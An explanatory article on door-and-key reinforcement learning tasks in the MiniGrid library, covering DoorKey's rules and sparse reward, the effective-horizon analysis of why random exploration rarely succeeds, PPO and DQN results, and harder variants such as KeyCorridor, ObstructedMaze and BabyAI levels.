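# Door-and-key tasks in reinforcement learning: sparse rewards, sequential subgoals and what success shows

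## What is a door-and-key task?

A door-and-key task is a small puzzle that researchers use to test programs that learn by trial and error. The learner controls a figure on a grid. The figure starts in a room with a key on the floor and a locked door in the wall, and it has to pick up the key, unlock the door and walk to a marked square in the next room. A person who can see the layout can solve this in seconds, but the learner starts with no information about what a key does, and in the standard version it gets no reward until it reaches the marked square. Much of the research on these tasks uses DoorKey, a family of four such puzzles in the free software library MiniGrid.

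### Agents, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that deals with learners of this kind. The *agent* is the learner, and the *environment* is everything it acts on, which here means the grid, the objects and the rules. The *state* is a full description of the environment at a given time step. At each step the agent chooses an *action*, which leads to a new state and a number called the *reward*, which is often zero. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the agent succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

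The agent often can't observe the full state. It may see only the squares in front of it, so it must search for the rest or remember it. This is called partial observability. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023), which documents the library, defines its environments in these terms.

The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In current work it is usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. Learning means changing the policy so that it brings in more reward over the whole episode, except that later reward counts for less. How much less depends on the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at the coming steps, the agent tries to maximise the *return*:

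G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use a discount factor γ of 0.99 for their DoorKey experiments. This reduces a reward 300 steps away to about a twentieth of its undiscounted value.

The *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps to its policy. A state that gives no reward, such as holding the key, can still have a high value because of the later rewards it can lead to.

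Work on these tasks often uses two algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and DQN (deep Q-network). PPO adjusts the policy directly by raising the probability of actions that turned out better than the value function predicted, and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. DQN trains a network to estimate the return from each possible action, then usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Neither algorithm learns an explicit model of the environment that it could use to plan.

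### The rules of DoorKey

A DoorKey grid is a walled square, divided into two rooms by a wall from top to bottom. The agent and a yellow key start in the left room. The dividing wall has one yellow door, which starts locked, and the goal is a green square in the bottom right corner of the other room. The layout changes from episode to episode, so memorising a sequence of moves helps little. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) writes the rules as equations and allows the dividing wall anywhere from the third column to the third from last. Under another of its equations, the agent can only be in the left room while the door is locked, and this constraint makes up most of the puzzle.

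The library provides four grid sizes, 5×5, 6×6, 8×8 and 16×16, counting the outer wall. The smallest therefore has only two rooms of three squares each.

The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle and done. The library's documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, lists drop and done as unused, meaning only that no solution needs them. The agent can still choose them. Because actions work the same way across MiniGrid, an agent carrying the key can put it back on the floor by choosing drop at the wrong moment. Toggle opens or closes a door, and unlocks it if the agent holds the matching key.

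The agent can pick up the key only from an adjacent square, while facing it. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that, for a given layout, the agent can unlock the door from exactly one position, directly in front of the door and facing it, while holding the key. Anywhere else, these actions use up a step and have no effect. By default, once the layout is fixed, the same action in the same state always has the same result.

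The agent sees a block of 7×7 squares in the direction it faces, including the one it stands on. It cannot see through walls or closed doors, so the goal stays out of sight until the door opens. The environment encodes each square as three whole numbers, for object, colour and state. The state number describes doors, and is 0 for open, 1 for closed and 2 for locked. A locked yellow door is (4, 4, 2), and the same door after a successful toggle is (4, 4, 0). The environment also supplies the direction the agent faces and a line of text that gives the steps, "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". Many agents do not receive this text. For example, the network that Kayal and colleagues train takes in only the view.

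### What success pays

The reward for reaching the goal is

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

and an episode that runs out of time pays zero. The documentation page does not give the limit as a number. Schraner (2022), in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, reports 640 steps for the 8×8 grid. That is ten times the square of the grid's side, which is the rule in MiniGrid's code. It makes 250 steps for the smallest grid and 2,560 for the largest.

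In the 8×8 grid, an agent that reaches the goal at step 20 receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 20/640, or about 0.97. At step 300 it receives about 0.58, and at the last step 0.1. Picking up the key and opening the door give no reward. An agent that gets through the door but runs out of time one square short of the goal receives zero, the same as one that spends the whole episode turning on the spot. A reward like this, which is zero at every step except when the whole task is complete, is called a *sparse reward*.

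Discounting reduces the value of a late success much more than the formula does. With γ at 0.99, the success at step 20 is worth 0.80 when measured from the start of the episode, and the success at step 300 is worth 0.03. Most learners at first reach the goal by chance and late in the episode, so they get a very weak signal about their opening moves.

Some papers report the share of episodes that succeed, while others report the average reward per episode, which depends on both how often the agent succeeds and how quickly. Schraner trained PPO on the 8×8 grid for 10 million steps and reports an average reward of 0.29. That average could come from an agent that succeeds in three episodes out of ten, taking about 20 steps each time, or from one that succeeds in half of them, taking 300 steps each time.

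The name DoorKey does not guarantee identical conditions either. Schraner's agents see the whole grid. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) sets a limit of 500 steps on the 16×16 grid, about a fifth of the default, and adds a 5% chance that the key drops to a neighbouring square after the agent picks it up. The library's guide to building new puzzles, the Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments*, builds a near-copy of DoorKey with a limit of four times the side squared. For an 8×8 grid that is 256 steps, and under MiniGrid's formula the 20-step success would earn a reward of 0.93 instead of 0.97. These differences are mostly small, but they make it risky to compare two papers' scores to the second decimal.

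### One episode, action by action

Here is a possible 6×6 layout. A is the agent, K is the key, D is the locked door, G is the goal, # is a wall and a dot is empty floor. The agent starts facing right.

```
# # # # # #
# A . # . #
# . . D . #
# . . # . #
# K . # G #
# # # # # #
```

| Step | Action | Result | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | turn right | faces down, towards the key | 0 |
| 2 | forward | moves down one square | 0 |
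| 3 | forward | stands next to the key | 0 |
| 4 | pick up | holds the key: first subgoal | 0 |
| 5 | turn left | faces right | 0 |
| 6 | forward | moves to the room's second column | 0 |
| 7 | turn left | faces up | 0 |
| 8 | forward | stands beside the door | 0 |
| 9 | turn right | faces the door | 0 |
| 10 | toggle | door unlocks and opens: second subgoal | 0 |
| 11 | forward | stands in the doorway | 0 |
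| 12 | forward | enters the second room | 0 |
| 13 | turn right | faces down | 0 |
| 14 | forward | moves down one square | 0 |
| 15 | forward | reaches the goal: third subgoal, episode ends | 0.96 |

No shorter solution exists for this layout. A *subgoal* is an intermediate state that the agent must or may reach on the way to the goal. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up the key, then open the door, then reach the goal. This order comes from the rules of the grid, not from the reward, since the agent cannot open the door without the key or get past the wall without opening the door.

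For an agent that already follows this route, the value function rises as the agent progresses, which the reward column doesn't show. With γ at 0.99, the value is 0.84 at the start, 0.87 once the agent holds the key, 0.92 once the door is open and 0.96 just before the last move. An untrained agent hasn't learned what comes after picking up the key, so it has no reason to rate the state with the key above the state without it.

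Nowak (2026), in *StructRL*, describes a DoorKey state by the agent's position and direction, the object it carries and the condition of the door. These are enough to predict the next state, but the reward also depends on how many steps have passed. Strictly, a complete state therefore includes the step count, and Nowak notes that this description omits it.

None of this is hard to program by hand. *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models* (2025) prints a short routine for Unlock, a related task that ends at the door. The routine finds the key on the map, computes a path to it, picks it up, computes a path to the door and unlocks it. This requires the whole map. The hand-written bot in *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), a study of agents that follow written instructions, can work with a partial view. It keeps a stack of subgoals and a record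 of the squares it has seen. When it meets a locked door, it puts "find the key" on top of the stack and, if the key is not in view, "explore" on top of that. The programmers already knew what keys do. DoorKey is interesting because it tests whether a learner can find that out from a reward that arrives only at the end.

### Where the tasks came from, and what they are for

Keys and doors entered the field through research on hierarchical learning, which studies agents that build long behaviours out of reusable skills. George Konidaris and Andrew Barto's *Building Portable Options* (2007) tested whether a skill learned in one set of rooms would carry over to the next. It used a "lightworld", a chain of rooms with locked doors, and in some rooms the agent had to fetch a key before it could use the lock. In the 2010s attention moved to Atari video games, where deep reinforcement learning had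 its first famous successes but famously failed at Montezuma's Revenge, which opens with a key and locked doors.

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues built MiniGrid because they wanted a world in which an agent could carry out commands such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left", and they found the available grid libraries inadequate. It ran at more than 3,000 frames per second on a laptop, whereas Atari games are slow to run and awkward to modify. They developed it at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and kept the code simple and easy to change because graduate students there were the main users, according to the 2023 paper by Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues. The library has since grown well beyond DoorKey. EnvPool's *Minigrid*, the documentation of a package that runs many environments in parallel, lists 81 MiniGrid environments apart from the BabyAI ones, including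 harder variants of DoorKey in which the key is in a different room.

Researchers say that door-and-key tasks test three abilities. The first is exploration, which means trying actions to find out what they lead to. The Farama Foundation has this use in mind on its DoorKey page, where it describes the task as difficult for classical algorithms because the reward is sparse. It recommends DoorKey for experiments with curiosity or with a curriculum, which orders training tasks from easy to hard.

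Researchers also use door-and-key tasks to test hierarchical skill. Kayal and colleagues chose DoorKey partly because the agent must visit states in a particular order. They reasoned that methods that learn skills might detect this order, while methods that only count visits would not. *Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) uses an 8×8 version for a similar purpose, testing its subgoal-based method on a single agent before moving to teams.

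The third is planning, which means choosing an action by working out the consequences of possible action sequences before acting. *COvolve* (2026), which has language models write both the puzzles and the policies that solve them, calls MiniGrid "suitable for general planning tasks", and the routine for Unlock does plan, since it computes its whole path before the first move. But this is the loosest of the three claims, because solving the puzzle doesn't show that the solver planned. A trained network that only reacts to each view could take the same fifteen actions and receive the same reward of 0.96.

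## Why does random trial and error so rarely reach the goal?

PPO and DQN both learn from differences between returns, but every episode returns zero until the first success. PPO's value function soon predicts about zero everywhere, and no action turns out better than predicted. DQN moves its estimate for each action towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. When every reward is zero, a network that outputs zero everywhere already fits these targets perfectly.

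An agent that has not yet received a reward acts almost at random. Its network starts with random weights, so it may slightly favour some actions, but these preferences have nothing to do with keys or doors. PPO implementations often add a small bonus for spreading probability over all the actions, and without rewards to counter it, this bonus pushes the policy towards choosing uniformly at random. The time before learning starts therefore depends on how often random play succeeds. If one random episode in 10,000 reaches the goal, the agent needs about 10,000 episodes on average to get its first reward. In the 8×8 grid, at 640 steps per episode, that is 6.4 million steps.

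### The worst case

An agent that chooses among A actions at each of T steps can produce A^T different action sequences. In the worst case only one of them earns a reward, as with a combination lock that gives no feedback until every digit is right. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that no learner can do much better in that case than trying sequences in random order.

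The argument is short. When the rules are deterministic, a failed episode rules out exactly one sequence and gives no information about the others. To have an even chance of finding the right one, the learner must work through about half of them, which takes

T × A^T / 2

steps. With six actions and 100 steps this is about 3 × 10^79.

An agent that chooses evenly among seven actions has a 1 in 4.7 trillion chance of making exactly the fifteen moves in the earlier 6×6 example. Its chance of solving DoorKey is much higher, because a great many other sequences also succeed. The agent has 360 steps, can waste most of them, and can take any route. An empty room with a goal in the corner also allows wasted steps and many routes, yet random play does far better there than in DoorKey.

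### What the key and the door add

In an empty room, any position can be on the way to the goal, and a wrong move only delays the agent. DoorKey also requires the agent to pick up a key and unlock a door, and each action works in very few situations. In the 6×6 example, the agent can stand on seven squares of the left room before it has the key and face in four directions, and "pick up" works in only two of these 28 combinations. Once the agent carries the key, there are 32 combinations, and "toggle" unlocks the door in only one. Even in that position, facing the right way, a random agent chooses "toggle" only one time in seven.

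The agent can also undo its own progress. Whenever it carries the key and faces empty floor, a random action has a one-in-seven chance of dropping the key. The agent therefore rarely carries the key for long, and it has to reach the door during one of these short periods. If it opens the door, another toggle closes it.

Random play rarely reaches the goal because it has to complete every stage in the same episode, and the chances of completing each stage multiply. Suppose it gets the key in one episode out of five, goes on to open the door one time in fifty, and then reaches the goal one time in four. It would complete the task in about one episode out of 1,000. The stages also share one step limit, so taking longer to get the key leaves less time for the rest.

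### Measuring difficulty: BRIDGE and the effective horizon

The worst-case formula gives the same number for every task with the same A and T, so it can't explain why agents solve some and fail at others. To find a measure that could, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 tasks with tables listing the result of every action in every state. The tasks include 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a benchmark of computer-generated game levels) and 33 from MiniGrid. To build each table, a program started from the first state and tried every action in every state it reached, until it found no new states.

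Their measure comes from a deliberately simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. To choose its first action, GORP tries each possible action in m episodes, acts at random for the rest of each episode, and averages the returns. It keeps the action with the highest average. It then replays that action and chooses the second one the same way, and so on to step T. In some tasks it has to try every sequence of k actions, instead of single actions, before it switches to random play.

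The cost is easy to count. GORP makes T decisions, each decision involves A^k sequences, each sequence takes m episodes, and each episode has T steps. The total is

T² × A^k × m = T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A m

and log_A is the logarithm to base A. Laidlaw and colleagues take the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and call it the *effective horizon*. It takes the place of T in the exponent. A task with 100 steps and an effective horizon of 5 is, for a learner that explores at random, roughly as hard as a combination lock with five dials.

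PPO and DQN are much more complicated than GORP, so Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the effective horizon also predicts how many steps these algorithms need. They ran both for up to 5 million steps on each of 155 tasks. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. Where PPO succeeded, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. For DQN, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.15. The number of steps one algorithm needs predicts the number the other needs about as well as the effective horizon does, with a correlation of 0.77. The effective horizon's predictions are rough in absolute terms, with a median error of a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

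The effective horizon also distinguishes delayed rewards from rewards given only for complete success, which descriptions of sparse reward tend to conflate. If every correct action in a task earns 1 point, the effective horizon is close to 1, because even random play shows which first action is better. It stays the same if all the points are given at the end, because episodes with more correct actions still end with more points. Delay alone therefore does not make a task hard for this kind of learner, and DoorKey is hard because it gives no reward for partial success.

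### The bound for a single final reward

For tasks like DoorKey, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a simple bound. They assume that reaching the goal pays 1 at any time before the limit, that everything else pays 0, and that there is no discounting. Let p be the lowest chance that random play still succeeds, taken over every situation, and every action in it, from which success is still possible. Then

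H ≤ 1 + log_A( log(2T) / p )

where the inner logarithm is the natural one.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that GORP needs to try only single actions, so k = 1. Under random play, the value of an action is the probability of reaching the goal afterwards. If the goal is out of reach after that action, this probability is zero. If the goal is still within reach, some sequence of moves leads there, and random play has some chance of making those moves, so the probability is above zero. An agent that always picks the highest-value action therefore never puts the goal out of reach, so it must reach the goal by the time the steps run out.

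The second part concerns the number of episodes GORP needs at each step, where one success is enough. Because only success is rewarded, a single success after an action proves that the action was not a mistake. The chance that m random episodes all fail is at most (1 − p)^m, which is less than e^(−pm). Setting m to log(2T)/p makes that bound 1/(2T). GORP makes T such decisions, so the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most one half, which the definition allows.

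The bound can be very loose, as it is in the smallest empty room (5×5, with three actions). Laidlaw and colleagues put p at about 0.00137, or 1 in 729, the chance that an agent in the far corner, facing the wrong way with six steps left, makes exactly the six moves it needs. With T at 100, the bound is 8.5, or more than 100 million steps. But GORP rarely ends up in that corner with so little time left. For their reported figures, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used the full tables to calculate how likely GORP is to go wrong at each step, working back from the last. This lowers the bound to 1.6, or 60,000 steps.

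### How hard DoorKey is

The table gives their results for DoorKey, the largest empty room, Unlock, and KeyCorridor, in which the agent must fetch a key from one room to reach an object locked in another. S is the room size and R is the number of rows. Every episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent has six actions, except in the empty room, where it can only turn and move forward.

| Task | Shortest solution | States | Effective horizon, at most | Steps this predicts | Steps PPO needed | Steps DQN needed |
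| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey 5×5 | 11 | 265 | 3.6 | 6.3 million | 70,000 | 145,000 |
| DoorKey 6×6 | 14 | 1,300 | 5.0 | 75 million | 722,000 | 285,000 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 17 | 9,240 | 6.6 | 1.3 billion | 835,000 | 723,000 |
| DoorKey 16×16 | 29 | 358,000 | 14.1 | 1.0 × 10^15 | over 5 million | over 5 million |
| Empty 16×16 | 27 | 785 | 7.9 | 59 million | 178,000 | 381,000 |
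| Unlock | 15 | 1,080 | 4.6 | 38 million | 179,000 | 270,000 |
| KeyCorridor S3R1 | 15 | 169 | 4.1 | 15 million | 331,000 | 172,000 |
| KeyCorridor S3R2 | 15 | 4,900 | 4.7 | 42 million | 632,000 | 340,000 |
| KeyCorridor S3R3 | 17 | 108,000 | 5.5 | 180 million | 1.0 million | 1.3 million |
| KeyCorridor S4R3 | 20 | 603,000 | 9.1 | 117 billion | over 5 million | over 5 million |

The predicted number of steps is T² × A^H, with H unrounded. The lengths of the shortest solutions come from another measure in BRIDGE, the number of steps a planner must look ahead if it ignores everything after those steps. In a task with one reward, this number equals the length of the shortest solution.

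The shortest solutions in the two 16×16 grids are almost equally long, 29 moves with the key and door and 27 without, yet the prediction for DoorKey is about 17 million times higher. The effective horizons, 14.1 and 7.9, make this gap look smaller than it is because they are exponents with different bases, 6 for DoorKey and 3 for the other grid.

The lock accounts for only part of the difficulty. Half of DoorKey's six actions do nothing most of the time, which alone would slow a random walker down, while the agent in the empty room has no useless actions. FourRooms, another MiniGrid task in BRIDGE, gives some idea of how much this matters. It has six actions and no keys, and its shortest solution takes 15 moves. Its effective horizon is at most 5.1, about the same as for the 6×6 DoorKey, whose shortest solution takes 14 moves. A small grid with a lock can therefore be about as hard for random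 play as a large grid without one.

The drop action also increases the number of states. The smallest DoorKey grid, with six free squares and a doorway, has 265 states because the agent can leave the key on almost any square. Without the drop action, it would have fewer than 70.

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. KeyCorridor S3R3 has nearly twelve times as many states as the 8×8 DoorKey but a lower effective horizon, probably because its tiny rooms keep everything close together. MultiRoom-N6, a chain of six rooms with closed but unlocked doors, has only 11,200 states, but its effective horizon is 24.8 and neither PPO nor DQN solved it.

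### What PPO and DQN needed in practice

Both algorithms solved the three smaller DoorKey grids within a million steps, and neither solved the largest in 5 million. The effective horizon predicts this order of difficulty, but it overestimates the number of steps PPO needed by a factor of about 90 on the 5×5 grid, 100 on the 6×6 and 1,600 on the 8×8. GORP itself needed 817,000 steps on the 5×5 and 6.8 million on the 6×6, and had still not solved the 8×8 after 100 million.

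A likely reason is generalisation: a network applies what it learned in one state to similar states. GORP learns each step separately and plays at random again after every decision. A network that has learned to walk up to the door from one square may do so from the next square without needing a new success to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest this explanation for a 30-step version of the Atari game Pong. The effective horizon predicts that learning will take about 5 billion steps, but both PPO and DQN need fewer than 500,000. They suspect that the networks learn to hit the ball once and reuse the skill in later rallies. They don't test the idea on DoorKey, but the widening gap there fits it.

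For a single task, the effective horizon gives only a rough idea of whether a given algorithm will succeed. PPO failed on FourRooms, although the prediction is only 95 million steps and DQN solved it in 326,000. PPO did solve BlockedUnlockPickup, in which a ball blocks the locked door, in 1.8 million steps, although the prediction is over a trillion.

The PPO and DQN figures are also somewhat generous to the algorithms. Laidlaw and colleagues stopped each run the first time the agent achieved the best possible return in a test episode, took the median of five runs, and reported the better of two settings for each algorithm. The theory has no discounting, but they trained with a discount factor of 0.99 on MiniGrid because both algorithms did much worse without it.

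### Finding a success, not looking ahead

The proof implies that if an agent knew exactly how well random play does after each action in DoorKey, it could solve the task by always taking the action with the highest such value, without planning even two steps ahead. Picking up the key has a higher value than walking past it because it gives random play a better chance of reaching the goal, even though the random policy has no tendency to use the key.

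Laidlaw and colleagues first noticed this property in their data, where acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. It is optimal in 84% of the tasks that PPO solved and 40% of those it failed. They call the result surprising, and for Atari and Procgen it is. For MiniGrid, the proof guarantees the property in all 33 tasks, so it isn't really an empirical finding there. Outside MiniGrid, the property holds in 71 of 122 tasks.

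The guarantee depends on the task having only one reward. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which one opening move pays 0.75 at once and another begins the only sequence that pays 1. Random play almost never completes that sequence, so the better opening's value under random play is close to zero, and a greedy agent takes the 0.75. The agent has to look further ahead to avoid this mistake. DoorKey has no smaller reward of this kind.

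The standard version of DoorKey also gives a larger reward for a faster finish, which BRIDGE leaves out. The argument mostly still holds, because every success gets a positive reward. Actions that keep the goal within reach therefore have values above zero, and the greedy agent still reaches the goal. But it may not take the shortest route, because the moves that most help a random walker are not always the quickest.

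Agents fail on the 16×16 grid because they have to estimate these tiny values from experience, not because they have to look ahead. With k at 1, the predicted steps amount to about 105 random episodes per candidate action on the 5×5 grid, about 22,000 on the 8×8, and roughly 17 billion on the 16×16. The right action has the higher value in all three, but on the largest grid almost any sample of practical size contains no successes, so every action looks equally worthless. This is also why extra rewards for picking up the key can help so much, and why solving DoorKey is weak evidence that an agent plans.

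### One layout and 100 steps

These figures are for a simplified DoorKey, because Laidlaw and colleagues used a single layout for each task, the one that MiniGrid generates from random seed 0. An agent can solve a single layout with deterministic rules by learning a fixed list of moves, but in the standard task it has to learn what keys and doors have in common across layouts. The effective horizon doesn't measure this added difficulty, which may be large. PPO needed 835,000 steps for the single 8×8 layout, whereas Schraner's PPO agent still averaged only 0.29 on the 8×8 grid after 10 million steps. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the layouts may not explain the whole gap.

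A different seed could also give different numbers. A key between the agent and the door makes the task easier than one in a far corner, and with one layout per size, it is hard to know how typical each layout is.

But the figure of 10^15 steps probably overstates the difficulty of the standard version, perhaps by a lot, because BRIDGE ends every MiniGrid episode after 100 steps. The default limit for the 16×16 grid is 2,560 steps, and a random walker succeeds more often when it has 25 times as long.

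Calculating the effective horizon also requires the complete table of states. For MiniGrid, Laidlaw and colleagues left out any task with more than a million states. Changing layouts would multiply the number of states. The original theory does not cover rules that involve chance, but a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the measure to environments with such rules.

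### How much of the difficulty is due to randomness?

*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* divides the difficulty of a task into two parts: how hard it is to visit all the states, and how hard it is to work out a good policy from the data those visits produce. One of its measures for the second part is how much value varies between the states that a single action can lead to. When the rules are deterministic, each action leads to only one state, so this measure is zero. By this standard, a DoorKey grid with a fixed layout is hard only because its states are hard to visit, which agrees with the result about greedy play.

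The paper that introduces Colosseum, a software package for measuring how hard environments are, favours the diameter as a measure of how difficult states are to visit. The diameter is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. The paper uses Colosseum to analyse MiniGrid's empty rooms. In one experiment, the environment replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one more and more often. The diameter grew more than proportionally, because deliberate movement became harder. The benchmark results cover empty and connected rooms but not DoorKey, so they support the general point but don't measure how much difficulty the locked door adds.

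The diameter assumes an agent that can head for a state on purpose, which an untrained PPO or DQN agent can't do. BRIDGE makes it possible to estimate what this costs. Laidlaw and colleagues also calculate a bound for R-MAX, an older algorithm that explores systematically. R-MAX keeps a table of what each action did in each state and assumes that every action it hasn't tried pays the maximum reward. It then plans a route towards that imagined reward. In every episode it either already follows an optimal policy or tries at least one new combination of state and action. It therefore needs at most one episode per combination, or

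S × A × T

steps, where S is the number of states. For the 16×16 DoorKey this is 215 million steps, compared with 10^15 for random exploration. On the 8×8 grid it is 5.5 million, compared with 1.3 billion.

So most of the difficulty comes from exploring at random, and much less from the puzzle itself. But R-MAX depends on identifying repeated states, which is easy in a single layout. When the layout changes every episode, most states are new, so a table of earlier ones helps little.

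## How do designers make the tasks easier or harder?

The simplest setting to change is the size of the grid. A larger DoorKey grid makes the key and the door harder to find by chance, but the agent still has to complete the same three steps. To test something other than exploration, designers add rooms, locks and obstacles, and MiniGrid has a family of tasks that add these more or less one at a time.

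### More rooms and hidden keys

MultiRoom, the row of rooms with unlocked doors, comes in versions with two, four or six rooms. Each door hides the next room, so the agent has to keep moving into new rooms with no sign that it is getting closer to the goal. The Farama Foundation's *Multi Room* calls the task extremely difficult to solve with reinforcement learning alone. Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues (2022) compared four exploration methods on longer rows in *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*. Some methods succeeded with seven rooms, but all four struggled with twelve slightly larger ones. MiniHack, a library of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, makes MultiRoom harder by adding locked doors, monsters or lava.

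KeyCorridor adds a search, because the agent must find a key in one room to reach a ball locked in another. The instruction doesn't give the key's location, so the agent should remember which rooms it has already tried. The Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* lists six sizes, from one row of tiny rooms to three rows of larger ones, and recommends them for curricula. In LockedRoom, the agent also needs a key from another room, but the instruction identifies that room by its colour, according to the Farama Foundation's *Locked Room*. An agent that can use the instruction has little searching to do, so the difficulty lies more in understanding language.

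These tasks also change which actions are useful. The agent can carry only one object at a time, so in KeyCorridor it must put the key down before it can pick up the ball. In DoorKey, dropping the key only delays the agent. The KeyCorridor documentation lists drop and toggle as unused, which must be a mistake, because the agent needs toggle to open doors.

### Blocked doors, boxes and chains of keys

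The Farama Foundation's *Blocked Unlock Pickup* describes a four-step solution to the task: move the ball away from the locked door, pick up the key, open the door and pick up the box behind it. The agent's instruction mentions only the box.

ObstructedMaze combines several obstacles, and its version names encode them. In "1Dlhb", the letters after the D mean that the door is locked, the key is hidden in a box, and a ball blocks the way. The Farama Foundation's *Obstructed Maze Dlhb* describes this version, which has only two rooms. In the full version, the target is in one of the four corners of a 3×3 maze.

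Because the versions differ by one obstacle at a time, comparing results across them can show how much harder each obstacle makes the task. The four methods that Ramesh and colleagues compared did about equally well on 2Dlh, which has locked doors and hidden keys, but all four struggled on 2Dlhb, which adds only the blocking balls.

In UnlockToUnlock, the first key opens the way to a second key, which opens the way to the target. The table lists the number of subgoals in each task for the easiest layout, including the final subgoal but not counting putting a key down.

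| Task | Fewest subgoals | What they are | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlock | 2 | key, door | the basic use of a key |
| DoorKey | 3 | key, door, goal square | a second room to cross |
| UnlockPickup | 3 | key, door, box | putting the key down |
| KeyInBox | 3 | box, key, door | a key that is out of sight |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 4 | ball, key, door, box | clearing an obstacle |
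| LockedRoom | 4 | door, key, locked door, goal square | using the instruction |
| KeyCorridor | 4 | door, key, locked door, ball | searching and remembering |
| UnlockToUnlock | 5 | key, door, key, door, ball | one lock behind another |
| ObstructedMaze 1Dlhb | 5 | box, key, blocking ball, door, target | three obstacles at once |
| ObstructedMaze Full | 6 | as above, after one more door | a search of four corners |
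| MultiRoom with N rooms | N | N − 1 doors, goal square | a long stretch without reward |

More subgoals do not always make a task harder for a learner that explores at random. KeyCorridor S3R3 has more subgoals than the 16×16 DoorKey but a much lower effective horizon.

Standard methods still fail on the longer tasks. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested UnlockToUnlock, BlockedUnlockPickup and KeyCorridor. DQN made no progress on any of them, either alone or with a curiosity bonus, and neither did an agent run by a language model. DQN solved all three when it also received a reward for each subgoal. The obstacles are not the only reason for the failures, because PPO solved the single layout of BlockedUnlockPickup in BRIDGE.

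### What the agent sees, and whether the layout changes

A task can become a test of memory when the agent sees only part of its environment. In one BabyAI task, the agent must open two doors in a given order, but once it turns to the second door, it can't see whether the first is open. The Farama Foundation's *Open Two Doors* says that an agent needs memory to solve this effectively. A fixed order of subgoals doesn't guarantee that a task tests memory, though. In a similar task, the agent must open a red door before a blue one on the opposite side of the room, and the Farama Foundation's *Red Blue Door* notes that, surprisingly, an agent can solve it without memory.

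The view also affects exploration bonuses. When a MiniGrid agent turns, almost everything it sees changes, whereas a step forward changes much less. A bonus for unfamiliar views can therefore depend mostly on turning. Ramesh and colleagues instead computed the bonus from a view in all four directions, while the agent still chose its actions from the ordinary view. Their method then solved the twelve-room MultiRoom and a larger KeyCorridor, both of which it had failed to solve before, but it still failed on ObstructedMaze 2Dlhb.

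Most MiniGrid tasks, including DoorKey, generate a new layout for every episode, as *Rank the Episodes* (2021) points out, but designers can also keep the same layout throughout. Creus Castanver and colleagues trained agents on DoorKey with both fixed and changing layouts, and their subgoal rewards helped in both cases.

### BabyAI: instructions, distractors and unstated keys

BabyAI is a systematic attempt to separate the abilities that such tasks need. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues defined 13 competencies, built 19 levels, and stated which competencies are enough to solve each one. In every level, the agent receives an instruction and a program checks whether the agent has carried it out. The instructions are written in a small subset of English that allows about 2.5 × 10^19 of them. The larger levels take place in a 3×3 maze of rooms.

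Two of the competencies concern locked doors. The first is unlocking a door when the instruction requires it, as when the agent has to open a particular door that turns out to be locked. The second is unlocking a door that the instruction doesn't mention. If the instruction is to go to a ball and the ball is in a locked room, the agent has to work out that it needs a key.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues compared the levels by training a network on each one to imitate a million demonstrations by the bot. The table shows the share of new episodes each network solved and the average number of steps in a demonstration. All levels also require moving around a room.

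| Level | Other competencies | Solved (%) | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoToObj | none | 100 | 5 |
| GoToRedBallGrey | ignore grey boxes | 100 | 6 |
| GoToRedBall | ignore any other objects | 100 | 5 |
| GoToLocal | ignore objects, "go to" | 99.8 | 5 |
| PutNextLocal | ignore objects, "put" | 99.2 | 12 |
| PickupLoc | ignore objects, "pick up", location words | 99.4 | 6 |
| GoToObjMaze | maze | 99.9 | 71 |
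| GoTo | maze, ignore objects, "go to" | 99.4 | 57 |
| Pickup | maze, ignore objects, "pick up" | 99.0 | 58 |
| UnblockPickup | as Pickup, plus clearing the way | 99.0 | 57 |
| Open | maze, ignore objects, "open" | 100 | 32 |
| Unlock | as Open, plus unlocking | 98.4 | 82 |
| PutNext | maze, ignore objects, "put" | 98.8 | 90 |
| Synth | maze, ignore objects, clearing the way, unlocking, all four verbs | 97.3 | 50 |
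| SynthLoc | as Synth, plus location words | 97.9 | 48 |
| GoToSeq | as GoTo, plus sequences of commands | 95.4 | 73 |
| SynthSeq | as SynthLoc, plus sequences of commands | 87.7 | 82 |
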